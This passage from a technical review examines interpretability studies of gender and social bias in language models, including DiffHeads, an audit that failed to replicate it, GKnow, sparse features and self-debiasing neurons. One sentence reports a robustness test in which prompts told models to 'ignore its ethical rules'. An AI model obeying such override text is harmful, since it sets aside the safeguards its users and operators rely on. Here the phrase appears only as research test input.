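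Removing about 5% of the neurons from the classifier's input reduced its accuracy to chance. But switching off the top-scoring neurons in the model itself hardly changed the model's preferences, as measured by StereoSet. The score fell from 58.22 to 57.68 in Llama 3.2 1B and from 55.97 to 55.85 in GPT-2 small. One likely reason is that the information was available elsewhere. In GPT-2 small, a classifier given only the word embeddings was 73% accurate, the same as the one given the heads.

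### DiffHeads

Han and colleagues compare two ways of asking the same question. Direct prompts begin with "Please give the answer directly without any reasoning process", and step-by-step prompts end with "Let's think step by step". Across eight models, the judge labelled an average of 51.8% of direct answers unfair, compared with 9.4% of step-by-step answers. Other studies have not always found that reasoning reduces bias. Han and colleagues propose that certain heads produce biased answers under direct prompts and are mostly inactive when the model reasons. Their method, DiffHeads, aims to find those heads and switch them off.

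The judge first sorts the answers to both kinds of prompt into a fair set and an unfair set. Each head then gets a contribution score for each set:

$$S_h = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{r \in R} \big[\, \text{head}_h(r) \cdot \bar{v} \,\big]_+^2$$

Here $R$ is the set of token positions in the answer, $\text{head}_h(r)$ is the vector that head $h$ adds to the residual stream at position $r$, and $\bar{v}$ is a reference vector averaged from the answer's tokens. The dot product is large when the head pushes the stream toward the answer. The bracket turns negative values into zero, and squaring gives more weight to large values. For a hypothetical three-token answer with dot products of 2, −1 and 0.5, the score is (4 + 0 + 0.25)/3, or about 1.42.

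The formula contains no measure of bias. A head scores high if it pushes towards whatever the model answered, and bias enters only when the two sets are compared. Han and colleagues standardise the scores within each layer, take the top $k$ heads for unfair answers, and drop any that are also in the top $k$ for fair answers. (The paper's equation gives only a top-$k$ list, but its diagram describes this set difference.)

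They argue that the two sets match in content because every question appears in both styles. But unfair answers come mostly from direct prompts and fair answers mostly from step-by-step ones, so the sets also differ in instructions and answer length. The scoring could therefore select a head only because it is more active in short answers.

The table shows the percentage of unfair answers under direct prompts. In the two-turn version, the user first asks a question such as who is more trustworthy, and then names the two groups.

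| Dialogue | Model | All heads on | Random heads off | Selected heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One turn | Llama-3.1-8B | 57.9 | 68.1 | 28.5 |
| One turn | Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7 | 27.7 | 10.8 |
| Two turns | Llama-3.1-8B | 47.5 | 65.9 | 18.7 |
| Two turns | Qwen2.5-7B | 83.1 | 85.3 | 53.6 |

The average of the four rows falls from 55.1% to 27.9%, the 49.4% reduction that Han and colleagues report. For step-by-step prompts, they report a 40.3% reduction from a much lower starting average of 14.5%.

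The paper describes the harm to the models' other abilities as minimal. That is roughly true of Qwen, which lost about two percentage points on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. But Llama lost four points in mathematics and almost seven in general knowledge, where its accuracy fell from 58.8% to 52.1%. Neither test measures the quality of the answers to the fairness questions.

Han and colleagues' validation figure is less convincing than the table. It covers only Qwen, and they chose the heads by attention scores in the final layer instead of by the contribution score. Switching off the heads linked to unfair answers changed the unfairness rate by up to 18 points under direct prompts and up to 60 under step-by-step prompts. Switching off the heads linked to fair answers changed it by at most 2 and 7 points, respectively. But the figure plots the absolute change, so it doesn't show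 whether unfairness rose or fell. The paper's text describes the changes as increases, which is the opposite of what the method requires.

### A misleading correlation with length

Alam repeated the DiffHeads procedure on the same two models and again found a difference between the prompts. In Qwen, 80% of direct answers and 22.5% of step-by-step answers were labelled unfair. In Llama, the figures were 78% and 17%. Alam then asked whether the head scores reflected bias or only the length of the answers. Length could affect the scores because an answer that picks a group can stop after a few words, while one that declines to choose usually explains why.

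Alam compared the fairness map, which gives each head's score on unfair answers minus its score on fair ones, with a length map built from the same data. The length map ignores the fairness labels and gives each head's score on long answers minus its score on short ones. The two maps had a correlation of −0.950 in Qwen and −0.768 in Llama, so the supposed bias heads were largely the heads that scored higher on short answers. Further correlational checks, including one that scored only the first 12 tokens of every answer, supported the same conclusion.

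In a follow-up experiment, Alam gave Qwen the same 60 questions with four different prompts, adding a verbose one (explain the choice in detail) and a terse one (answer in one short sentence). The added prompts produced the long unfair answers and short fair answers that the original data lacked. The ten selected heads stayed the same throughout. The table shows how their score correlated with the unfair label and with length when the prompt was fixed.

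| Prompt | Correlation with "unfair" | Correlation with length | Labelled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | +0.780 | −0.679 | 60 |
| Step-by-step | +0.615 | +0.224 | 40 |
| Verbose | +0.387 | −0.277 | 60 |
| Terse | +0.725 | −0.025 | 60 |

When all four prompts were pooled, the score still had a correlation of −0.758 with length. Within individual prompts, the correlation was strong only for direct answers, close to zero for terse ones (where length explained 1% of the variance) and positive for step-by-step ones. The pooled correlation came mainly from differences between the prompts, and Alam rejected length as the explanation.

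Which of the four prompts the model received explained 64% of the variance in the score, while length and the fairness label together explained 52%. The prompts differ in wording, the position of the instruction and the format of the answer, and the experiment doesn't show which of these differences matters.

The label correlated positively with the score under every prompt, which is the best evidence in favour of DiffHeads. But in the terse answers, the label nearly coincided with naming a group, since 12 of the 13 fair answers contained no group word. We therefore can't tell from the correlation there whether a head carries a stereotype or helps to write the name of any group. Length and group naming together explained 53% of the variance in these answers, while length and the label explained 55%, a difference too small to separate the two explanations.

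Han and colleagues' finding that the heads are late in the network didn't reproduce either. Alam analysed the layers in eight ways, varying the model, the reference vector and the labelling rule, and none showed the heads concentrated in the late layers.

### What happened when the heads were off

Han and colleagues don't specify which layer the reference vector comes from, so Alam tried both the final layer and the head's own layer. He selected ten heads per model with each version. The table gives the percentage of unfair answers to 80 new questions, excluding answers the labelling rule couldn't classify.

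| Model | Reference vector | All heads on | Selected heads off | Unclassifiable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | final layer | 76.2 | 77.5 | 0 |
| Qwen | own layer | 76.2 | 87.3 | 1 |
| Llama | own layer | 70.8 | 79.5 | 7 |
| Llama | final layer | 70.8 | 58.2 | 25 |

Only the last row shows an apparent improvement, a reduction of 0.127 in the unfairness rate. Alam excluded that row because 25 of the 80 answers were unclassifiable, and attributes the reduction to broken output. In the other three rows, unfairness stayed about the same or rose. Switching off a different set of heads reliably changed both models' answers, so the procedure could detect an effect where there was one.

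Broken text can look fair because an answer counts as unfair only if it contains a recognizable choice between two groups. If Alam had counted the 25 unclassifiable answers as "not unfair", the rate in the last row would have been 40%. In an earlier test on 100 questions, switching off one random set of heads stopped 19 of Qwen's answers from counting as unfair. Fourteen of those 19 had faults such as doubled words ("People from the the north"), and the effect disappeared when Alam removed the faulty answers.

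Toxicity-based measures have the same weakness, since gibberish is rarely toxic. Zayed and colleagues noticed that switching off random heads made the text less coherent. Alam points out that in one comparison by Dasu and colleagues, random heads gave the best bias score, but perplexity was about a million times its normal value.

Switching off random heads can also change the unfairness rate without making the text incoherent. Alam tested ten random sets per model, choosing a substitute for each selected head from the same layer, and excluded any set that left more than 20% of answers unclassifiable. The remaining sets gave unfairness rates from 64.1% to 100% in Qwen and from 60.3% to 88.6% in Llama. A researcher who tested only one random set could therefore conclude that switching off random heads reduces bias, increases it or has no effect.

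These ranges offer some support for the original DiffHeads results. Han and colleagues reduced unfairness under direct prompts by 21 to 29 points, while the best of Alam's usable random sets reduced it by only 12. If the ranges also hold for Han and colleagues' questions, an accidental choice of heads is unlikely to explain the larger reduction. Broken text still could, since they don't report the quality of the answers they labelled.

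Changing the prompt had a much larger effect than switching off heads. Alam's questions, like those of Han and colleagues, asked the model to play a role. On 61 questions about protected groups, removing the role reduced Qwen's unfairness rate from 96.7% to 18.0%, while switching off the selected heads didn't change it.

### Limits of the audit and the controls it recommends

Alam's audit failed to reproduce the DiffHeads results, but the original numbers could still be right. Alam selected heads using 60 questions, while the original study used 2,516, and the smaller sample may have missed the right heads. Alam also ran both models in a compressed 4-bit form without testing whether compression affects the scores, and alone did the human labelling used to check the automatic labels. The labelling rule uses only the first 250 characters of an answer, and switching off the selected heads more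 than doubled the length of the answers.

The original paper also leaves out details needed for replication, including the value of $k$, so Alam chose 20. A different $k$ or reference vector might select heads that do reduce unfairness.

Alam recommends four controls for future studies:

- Switch off at least ten random sets of heads, matched to the selected ones, and report the full range of results.
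- Use the same scores to build a map for a rival explanation, such as the length of the answers.
- If the rival map matches the bias map, run an experiment that separates the two explanations, as the verbose and terse prompts did for length.
- Check the answers to the bias questions themselves for degraded text, and state how unclassifiable answers enter the unfairness rate.

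## Do the components carry stereotypes or knowledge of gender?

A component that leads a model from "nurse" to "she" may also lead it from "woman" to "she". Switching it off would then weaken a stereotype but also damage the model's English. Studies that find components by replacing "nurse" with "man" can't rule this out, because the replacement changes the pronoun whether "nurse" and "woman" share a signal for "female" that makes "she" more likely or reach the pronoun by separate routes. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to switch off the components found with "nurse" and then test the model on "woman".

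Veloso and Schütze built the GKnow benchmark for this kind of test, and they conclude that stereotypical and factual gender are badly entangled. Other work reports that a model can lose some of its bias while keeping its knowledge of demographic groups, but the two results conflict less than they seem to.

### Crossing the two kinds of gender

GKnow combines five kinds of cue with the same five kinds of answer: pronouns, explicit gender words such as "female", names, nouns with a gender in their meaning such as "sister", and stereotyped occupations or traits. "Mary is nice, isn't" pairs a name cue with a pronoun answer, and "She is a" can pair a pronoun cue with the answer "nurse". A prompt counts as stereotypical if either the cue or the expected answer is a stereotype, and as factual otherwise. The benchmark has 91,490 examples, and the experiments use 6,992 of them.

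The analysis concentrates on prompts that call for a pronoun or a gender word, because the models give the expected answers to other prompts probabilities of about 0.2% or less. On the pronoun prompts, Llama-3.1-8B gives "he" an average probability of 55% after a stereotypically masculine subject, but gives "she" only 15% after a stereotypically feminine one. After explicit gender words, the averages are 52% for "he" and 57% for "she". Some of what GKnow counts as a masculine stereotype may therefore be a general tendency to predict "he".

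### Circuits that work for both

Veloso and Schütze used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit for each type of prompt with a faithfulness of at least 0.8. They increased circuit size in steps of 10,000 edges, less than 1% of the model. They compared the circuits by overlap (the number of edges two circuits share, divided by the number in either) and by cross-task faithfulness, which measures how well a circuit found for one task reproduces the model's behaviour on another.

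In Llama, the stereotypical and factual circuits overlapped heavily. One stereotypical circuit, found with prompts like "The gender of the nurturing person is? Answer:", reached a faithfulness of 1.0 on factual prompts with a pronoun as the cue, meaning it fully reproduced the model's behaviour. It scored higher than the circuit found with those factual prompts, which can happen because the search stops once a circuit passes 0.8. Circuits found with nouns like "sister" also worked well on the stereotypical prompts.

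This is weaker evidence of entanglement than it looks because of how the researchers corrupted the prompts. They replaced stereotypically feminine subjects with a male word and stereotypically masculine ones with "woman", a swap that can't separate stereotyped gender from factual gender. The search for a stereotype circuit would therefore pick out edges that carry the factual gender of the replacement word, even if other edges carried the stereotype. Comparing "nurse" with "plumber" would avoid this, since neither word is gendered by definition.

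The circuits also seem fairly general. Those found for gender-word answers had an average faithfulness of 77.2% on prompts of that type and 72.9% on pronoun prompts. The paper doesn't test a circuit from a task unrelated to gender, which would show how much of this faithfulness any circuit of that size could achieve. This comparison matters because Hanna and colleagues' circuit for naming categories was moderately faithful on the nurse prompts.

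### Switching off the stereotype neurons

The neuron experiments are more direct because they don't depend on replacing one word with another. Veloso and Schütze scored each feed-forward neuron with integrated gradients, the same averaging that EAP-IG applies to edges. They raised the neuron's activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and measured the effect on the probability of the expected answer.

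They switched off the 10 or 50 neurons that scored highest on stereotypical prompts that ask for a gender word, then tested the model on both kinds of prompt. Fifty neurons are about 0.01% of the feed-forward neurons in Llama. The table shows how the models divided their probability among the expected answer, the opposite one and a neutral one ("they" or "person"), in that order.

| Model | Top 50 neurons | Stereotypical prompts | Factual prompts |
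|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | on | 67.7 / 28.9 / 3.4 | 91.5 / 7.2 / 1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | set to zero | 47.0 / 23.8 / 29.2 | 79.9 / 12.4 / 7.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | set to average | 61.5 / 31.2 / 7.3 | 88.2 / 9.7 / 2.1 |
| Olmo-7B | on | 63.7 / 26.6 / 9.7 | 90.1 / 8.0 / 2.0 |
| Olmo-7B | set to average | 49.8 / 32.8 / 17.5 | 57.5 / 25.0 / 17.5 |

Switching off the neurons chosen for their part in stereotypes affected the models' answers about factual gender more than their stereotypical answers. In Llama, setting these neurons to zero lowered the ratio of expected to opposite answers from 2.3 to 2.0 on stereotypical prompts and from 12.8 to 6.5 on factual ones. In Olmo, setting them to their averages lowered the ratio from 2.4 to 1.5 on stereotypical prompts and from 11.3 to 2.3 on factual ones. Olmo's most likely answer was correct for 98.9% of the factual prompts before the intervention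 and 73.1% after it. Switching off 50 random neurons in Llama changed the probabilities by no more than 0.02 points, so the damage there depends on which neurons are switched off.

Much of the apparent debiasing in Llama is a shift to neutral answers. On stereotypical prompts, the ratio of expected to opposite answers is about 2.0 after the intervention, whether the neurons are set to zero or to their averages. The choice mainly affects the share of neutral answers, which reaches 29% with zeros and 7% with averages. If a model answers "person" more often but still answers "female" more often than "male" by nearly the same ratio, it has kept most of its stereotype.

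The scoring method probably explains part of this. It gives a neuron a higher score for raising the probability of "female" whether or not the neuron also raises "male", so it can select neurons that produce gender words of any kind. A smaller test in Olmo also suggests that the selected neurons do more than encode stereotypes. After the researchers switched off the top five neurons for stereotypical pronoun prompts, the number of personal pronouns among the ten most likely next words fell from 308 to 130 across the test prompts, while the number of base-form verbs rose from 232 to 344. The model had lost some of its ability to predict where a pronoun belongs grammatically.

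Veloso and Schütze also looked at which words individual neurons promote. One neuron in layer 29 of Olmo raises "she" and "her" and lowers "he" and "his", and it ranks highly for names, for nouns like "sister" and for stereotypes. Another, in layer 28, raises "they", "he" and "she" together. All the readable neurons they list are in layers 23 to 31 of 32, close to the output. Shared neurons are to be expected there, since every route to "she" ends in the same word, so they don't show that the model stores the association between nurses and women together with the meaning of "woman".

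One possible remedy is to switch off only the neurons that rank highly for stereotypes but not for factual gender. In Llama, switching off 50 of these slightly raised the probability of the stereotypical answer, from 67.7% to 68.0%, and changed none of the model's preferred answers. The method therefore found no individual neurons that contributed only to the stereotype and had a noticeable effect. Such neurons may still exist, since removing the shared neurons from the ranking leaves weaker candidates. A stereotype could also depend on small contributions from more than 50 neurons.

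### How StereoSet hides the loss

Setting the top 50 neurons to zero also changed Llama's results on 104 gender items from StereoSet. The probability of the stereotypical continuation fell from 65.3% to 62.6%, and that of the anti-stereotypical one rose from 26.3% to 27.6%. The number of items where the model preferred the stereotypical continuation fell from 68 to 63. These changes are small and not statistically significant, but they are in the direction that debiasing researchers would want.

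On GKnow's factual prompts, the same intervention reduced correct answers from 100% to about 90%. StereoSet can't detect this loss because it counts every move away from the stereotypical continuation as an improvement and doesn't test whether the model still follows "woman" with "she". Its unrelated continuation helps catch models that produce nonsense, but not models that follow "woman" with "he". Other researchers tested general language ability after patching edges, but those tests could miss this error too.

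DiFair, a benchmark of real sentences, tests for stereotypes and knowledge of gender separately. In some sentences nothing indicates gender, so a model should have no preference, and in others a name or pronoun specifies it. Setting only ten neurons to zero reduced the gap between masculine and feminine answers from 45.6 to 40.3 points in sentences that specified a gender. In the other sentences, the gap went from 6.5 to 5.8 points, which was not a significant change. The intervention therefore reduced the preference mainly in sentences where the model should have one.

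### Sparse features as another unit

If one neuron serves several purposes, a researcher can look for a finer unit. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite a layer's activations $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_k f_k\, d_k$$

Each $d_k$ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and $f_k$ is its strength on the current text, which is zero for most features. Switching a feature off means removing its term from the sum. The features often correspond to recognisable topics or grammatical roles, and the dictionary can contain many more features than the layer has coordinates. But the training doesn't require the autoencoder to separate "female by stereotype" from "female by definition". If the model represents both with the same direction, one feature will probably cover both.

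The best-known early use of features against gender bias is in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses by their biographies, using training data in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. The classifier learned to rely on gender. The researchers then inspected the features that influenced it and switched off those that seemed to concern gender. This made the classifier much more accurate at identifying occupations in balanced data. The method separated gender from occupation, but not gender stereotypes from factual knowledge of gender, because the task required neither and both could be removed.

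Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested whether bias can go while knowledge stays. They gave the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, lists of eight names or professions and told it to label each with a gender or a race. Labelling names tests recognition, for which the data include correct answers. Labelling professions tests stereotypes, because a profession has no gender or race. The bias score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's labels, $P$, and an even split, $R$:

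$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, R) = \sum_c P(c) \log \frac{P(c)}{R(c)}$$

With base-2 logarithms, a profession scores 1 if the model always labels it female, 0.19 if it does so three times out of four, and 0 if the labels are evenly split.

They selected up to 100 features per layer, either by attribution (how much a feature contributes to the label) or by correlation (how regularly it is active when a group is present). For gender, switching off the features with the highest attribution for labelling names worked best. It reduced bias in the profession labels by 6.1% and raised accuracy on names by 0.8%. For race, the same approach reduced bias by 34.2% and accuracy by 2.1%.

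The gender result is weak evidence that the mechanisms are separate, because an intervention that leaves about 94% of the bias in place could easily leave recognition in place too. Nearly every profession kept exactly the same score, and the few that improved included cook, CEO and supervisor. Curiously, removing the features that contribute most to labelling names didn't make the model worse at labelling them. Shan and Mueller report that the leading features respond to formal phrasing and technical vocabulary, and suggest that these act as proxies in stereotypes about competence. Alternatively, the model may have enough other ways to recognise a name.

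The race result is more substantial, but it depends heavily on which features are switched off. Switching off only the features that both methods selected could increase race bias by more than 95%. Switching off the features that correlated with race in the profession task lowered accuracy on names by 14.5% and hardly reduced bias. The paper's two conclusions are hard to reconcile. Its summary calls stereotypes and recognition "mechanistically independent", while its discussion describes race bias as "deeply entangled" with recognition.

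### Feminine, masculine and neutral neurons

*Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) reports another kind of separation. The researchers searched the feed-forward networks of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B for neurons that are more active on feminine, masculine or gender-neutral sentences than on the other two kinds. Most of the neurons they found using the larger of their two datasets, which has 8,600 sentences of each kind, were in the first three layers. This resembles the early-layer effects in GPT-2.

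They then asked the models to rewrite sentences in a given gender while keeping that gender's neurons active and switching off the other two sets. When Qwen rewrote sentences from the larger dataset in feminine form, feminine words rose by 0.17 percentage points as a share of all words, or about one extra word in every 600, while masculine words fell by 0.04 points and neutral words by 0.09. The largest gain in either model was 0.89 points. Two human annotators saw a clearer benefit. With the neurons switched off, the share of rewrites judged to have the requested gender rose from 85% to 99% for one annotator and from 87% to 94% for the other. One of them also judged that fewer rewrites kept the original meaning, 86% instead of 93%.

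These results concern the difference between feminine and masculine wording, and they don't conflict with GKnow. Every sentence in the larger dataset contains a gendered term or its neutral equivalent, along with a matching pronoun, so a neuron in the first layers may simply detect words like "she" and "waitress". You et al. don't test whether the feminine neurons also respond to "nurse". Their smaller dataset would allow a similar test, because its source labels each sentence as consistent or inconsistent with a stereotype, but the main results don't use these labels.

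### Why the findings differ

GKnow and Shan and Mueller's study differ most obviously in their choice of unit, but that may not be the most important difference. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that feed-forward neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as autoencoder features do. None of these studies compared removing neurons with removing features in the same model on the same prompts, so an advantage for features remains possible but unproven.

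The difference in tasks matters more. Shan and Mueller measure knowledge by whether the model recognises the gender or race associated with a name. GKnow includes names among its factual cues, and the circuits it found with them transferred worst to other tasks. Names may well rely on partly separate components, in which case a model could still label "Mary" as female after losing some of the link between "woman" and "she", a link Shan and Mueller didn't test.

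Their test is also less sensitive because it counts the labels the model writes and ignores their probabilities. In GKnow, setting ten neurons to zero in Llama significantly reduced the expected answer's probability on factual prompts, from 91.5% to 90.1%, but the share of correct answers fell only from 100% to 98.9%. Judged by the share of correct answers alone, an intervention that slightly weakened factual gender would look almost harmless. A fair comparison would apply both interventions to GKnow's prompts, at strengths that reduce the stereotype by the same amount, and then measure each one's effect on "woman".

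### Whether a neuron has one job

Researchers turned to features largely because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Late in 2026, several groups challenged that view. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs. Cammarata warns that the figures depend on the cutoff for weak activations and on what counts as a single thing. In a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that most neurons in a newer Qwen model have a single dominant role, although some do have several.

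In work for Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream instead of what activates it. Their paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reports that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, but it adds "John" each time.

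Neurons also have a practical advantage, since using them requires no second network that only approximates the first. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, though they usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers. But a readable neuron may be only a small part of a computation. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by the pseudonymous forum author inneratom-ai, measures how many neurons a model has to keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. The largest Gemma 3 model needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest (21.5% compared with 37.9%), but about twenty times as many neurons in total.

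Finding a neuron with a single, clear function wouldn't establish whether it carries a stereotype or knowledge of gender. The "John" neuron has a single function but contributes to two unrelated facts. A neuron that adds "she" after both "nurse" and "woman" would also count as having a single function, and switching it off would remove both the stereotype and the correct pronoun. Cammarata's account of how neurons develop makes such sharing likely. It describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". A neuron for women could similarly expand to cover the occupations that the training text associates with them, and remain just as interpretable.

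## Comparing prompts and reasoning in chat models

Researchers found most of these circuits and neurons with prompts that a model completes in a word or two. Such prompts suit chat models poorly. Suppose a user says that Daniel and Susan both got difficult maths questions in a job interview, and asks who is good at maths. A chat model may well begin its reply with "There isn't enough information". Comparing the logits of "Daniel" and "Susan" at that point would mean comparing two words the model was very unlikely to write. If the model does name one of them, it may do so only after several sentences of reasoning, in which each word affects the next.

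Chat models also react strongly to instructions. In Alam's tests, removing a role-play instruction changed the answers far more than switching off attention heads did. Studies of chat models therefore tend to offer a "can't answer" option, ask the same question in several ways, or measure the whole reply. These designs are more realistic but less controlled, because prompts with different instructions are not minimal pairs.

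### What step-by-step reasoning changes

*Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (Pearman, Osborne and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on questions about gender from BBQ, StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and SocioEconomicQA, a newer test of socioeconomic bias. Each question had a stereotypical answer, an anti-stereotypical answer and an "unknown" option, which was always correct. In the direct condition, the model's answer was the option with the highest probability. In the other condition, the researchers added "Let's think step by step", let the model write out its reasoning, and then determined its answer in the same way.

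The table shows the percentage of "unknown" answers, with the direct condition before the arrow and the step-by-step condition after it.

| Model | BBQ | SocioEconomicQA | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 43.2 → 76.1 | 22.1 → 31.3 | 32.2 → 40.4 | 45.8 → 48.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.5 → 94.8 | 64.7 → 79.5 | 59.6 → 59.6 | 69.1 → 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.5 → 97.3 | 95.3 → 92.6 | 81.6 → 74.5 | 70.6 → 74.1 |
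| Qwen2.5-32B | 99.9 → 99.9 | 97.1 → 92.6 | 78.4 → 69.0 | 92.0 → 90.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 97.2 → 98.8 | 85.1 → 68.1 | 63.9 → 63.9 | 78.2 → 76.7 |

Reasoning made Llama and Mistral abstain more often on most of the tests, but it had little effect on the three Qwen-family models and sometimes made them abstain less. A model's remaining answers can also become more stereotypical while its abstention rate stays the same. QwQ, a model trained specifically to reason, abstained equally often on StereoSet with and without reasoning, but the paper's bias score implies that the stereotypical share of its remaining answers rose from 67% to 85% with reasoning.

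Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 8B on WinoBias in *Bias after Prompting* and also found no benefit from reasoning. They measured how much more often the model selected an occupation when the sentence contained "he" rather than "she", and averaged the size of this gap over 40 occupations. The gap was 27.8 points with a direct question and 34.4 with step-by-step reasoning. In sentences whose meaning settles whom the pronoun refers to, the gap rose from 7.3 to 15.6 points. By contrast, the models tested by Han and colleagues gave far fewer unfair answers when they reasoned.

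Some of the improvement on BBQ may come from memorization. Pearman and colleagues found text from BBQ's answerable questions word for word in the models' reasoning about its unanswerable ones. They also labelled 257 pieces of reasoning by hand and trained classifiers to label another 27,308. Logically coherent reasoning was about as common before biased answers as before "unknown" ones.

They scored each attention head by whether it attended more to the stereotypical or the anti-stereotypical words, and report the results for the three Qwen-family models on StereoSet. A few clusters of heads, such as heads 0 to 9 in layers 14 to 16 of Qwen2.5-7B, attended more to whichever answer the model went on to choose. Attention was more balanced when the models reasoned step by step.

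Although attention became more balanced, the answers did not improve, since none of the three models abstained more often on StereoSet after reasoning. More balanced attention is therefore a poor guide to whether a model has become less biased. The heads may only retrieve the chosen option, as ATLAS's layers may do, and they could do the same for a multiple-choice question about geography.

The researchers also trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the model's choice from its activations during the reasoning, using four layers per model. Most probes predicted the choice well, including in layers where attention showed little bias. Reasoning lowered the probes' accuracy in two models but raised it in Qwen2.5-32B. Pearman and colleagues conclude that gender bias "remains embedded" in the activations and that reasoning corrects it only superficially.

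The probes don't establish this, because they predict which answer the model will give. Any model about to choose an option has to represent that choice somewhere, whether or not a stereotype led to it. A better test would check whether a probe can still identify the stereotypical option when the model answers "unknown". Pearman and colleagues acknowledge that leakage between training and test data may have inflated the probes' accuracy, and that attention may not cause the biased answers.

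### Neurons behind "can't answer"

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *I Can Debias*, looked for the components that let a model avoid a biased answer, which they call "self-debiasing neurons". A neuron here is a column of the matrix that produces a layer's queries, keys or values, unlike the feed-forward units in GKnow. For each social category, they took ten questions that the model answered with a stereotype and ten that it answered without one. They switched off each neuron in turn and measured how much the layer's output changed. A neuron should qualify if this change is similar for questions with the same outcome and different for questions with opposite outcomes.

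The printed formula does not match this description. Let $W$ be the average distance between a neuron's response to one question and its responses to others with the same outcome, and $B$ the average distance to responses with the opposite outcome. Each question's contribution to the score then simplifies to

$$\log\!\left(1 + e^{(B - W)/\tau}\right)$$

where $\tau$ is a positive constant. This grows as the two outcomes become easier to tell apart, yet the method selects the neurons with the lowest scores. The paper has probably left out a minus sign.

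Switching off the selected neurons, which make up less than 2% of the parameters, lowered accuracy on BBQ questions without enough information from 70.9% to 4.7% in Mistral-7B, from 66.6% to 2.3% in Llama-3-8B and from 76.4% to 2.7% in Llama-3.1-8B. The models almost never chose "can't answer", which is the correct answer to these questions. Switching off random neurons from the same layers and matrices lowered accuracy by only about a tenth. Guessing among the three options would be right a third of the time, so switching off the selected neurons does more than add noise.

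Zhang and colleagues describe this as a biased-response rate above 95%, but the score counts every answer other than "can't answer" as wrong. A model that picked Daniel or Susan at random would score zero without following any stereotype. The result therefore shows that the models largely stopped abstaining, but not which person they chose. The effect is also not very specific, because accuracy on other tasks, including general knowledge and BBQ questions with a clear answer, fell by an average of 32.7%.

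The neurons' effects across categories also suggest a general role in abstaining. In Mistral, the neurons found with gender questions caused the largest loss in every category, including age, disability and nationality. The paper doesn't test unanswerable questions that don't involve a social group, such as which of two boxes is heavier. Those questions would show whether these neurons have anything to do with bias.

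The researchers then retrained only the selected neurons on BBQ, which raised accuracy on new questions from the same test to between 97.2% and 98.2%. Retraining neurons chosen only for their large weights worked about as well, at 97.1% to 97.9%. When the prompt also told the model to ignore its ethical rules or used similar tricks, retraining the selected neurons did better by 9.5 points in Mistral, 4.7 in Llama-3 and 0.7 in Llama-3.1.

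### Patching between two styles of request

A chat model may also treat people differently because of how they write. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) had GPT-4 write two versions of each of 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters. One version used features that linguists associate with women, such as "maybe", "isn't it?", "we" and "lovely", and the other was more direct.

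For emails and job applications, most of the four models tested gave plainer replies to the women-associated style. The differences were consistent but modest. GPT-4's emails, for example, averaged 60.2 on a formality scale for the women-associated style and 63.1 for the direct style. Signing off with a man's or a woman's name had no significant effect. Human raters found the women-associated rewrites less realistic, at 3.4 out of 5 compared with 4.3, so the models may have reacted partly to odd phrasing.

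The internal evidence comes from Llama-3.2-3B. At layer 5, a probe distinguished the two styles with 98.8% accuracy and identified a name's gender with 71.7% accuracy. The style result is unsurprising, since the researchers had added words like "maybe" to one set of prompts and removed them from the other. The paper's abstract suggests that style and names share a mechanism, but the fact that a probe can detect both at the same layer is weak evidence for that. The paper's own analysis describes the two as largely separate within the layer.

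Van Koevering and Field tested which layers matter by patching activations from the direct prompt into the run on the women-associated prompt, for 1,034 pairs and each of 28 layers. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-word probabilities before and after patching was 6.4 to 6.6 in layers 0 to 7, 5.9 in layer 15 and still 5.4 in layer 22. Van Koevering and Field interpret this as evidence that the early layers cause the effect of style on the replies.

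A large divergence shows only that the next-word probabilities changed, and a switch from "Subject" to "Sure" can produce one as easily as a change in formality. The values are also surprisingly large. With natural logarithms, a divergence of 6.5 means that the probabilities of likely next words changed by a factor of roughly 700 on average. A change of that size is hard to reconcile with a small difference in style between two requests for the same email, and suggests that patching disrupted the model.

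The likely cause is that the two prompts differ in length and wording, so their positions don't line up. A position that holds "maybe" in one may hold "email" in the other, and the paper doesn't explain how the positions were matched. Even perfect alignment would not have identified the important layers. If a researcher replaces the whole residual stream at every position, the model computes from then on exactly what it would have computed from the other prompt, whichever layer the researcher chose. This procedure should therefore produce a high, nearly flat curve. Useful comparisons would be the divergence between the two prompts without patching and the divergence after patching in an unrelated request.

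The steering experiment also gave reason for caution. The researchers added the difference between the two styles to the activations at layer 5 during generation. Moderate steering towards the women-associated style produced hedging, but equally strong steering in the opposite direction broke the formatting, and stronger steering in either direction produced repeated words.

### Removing race from a model, and adding it

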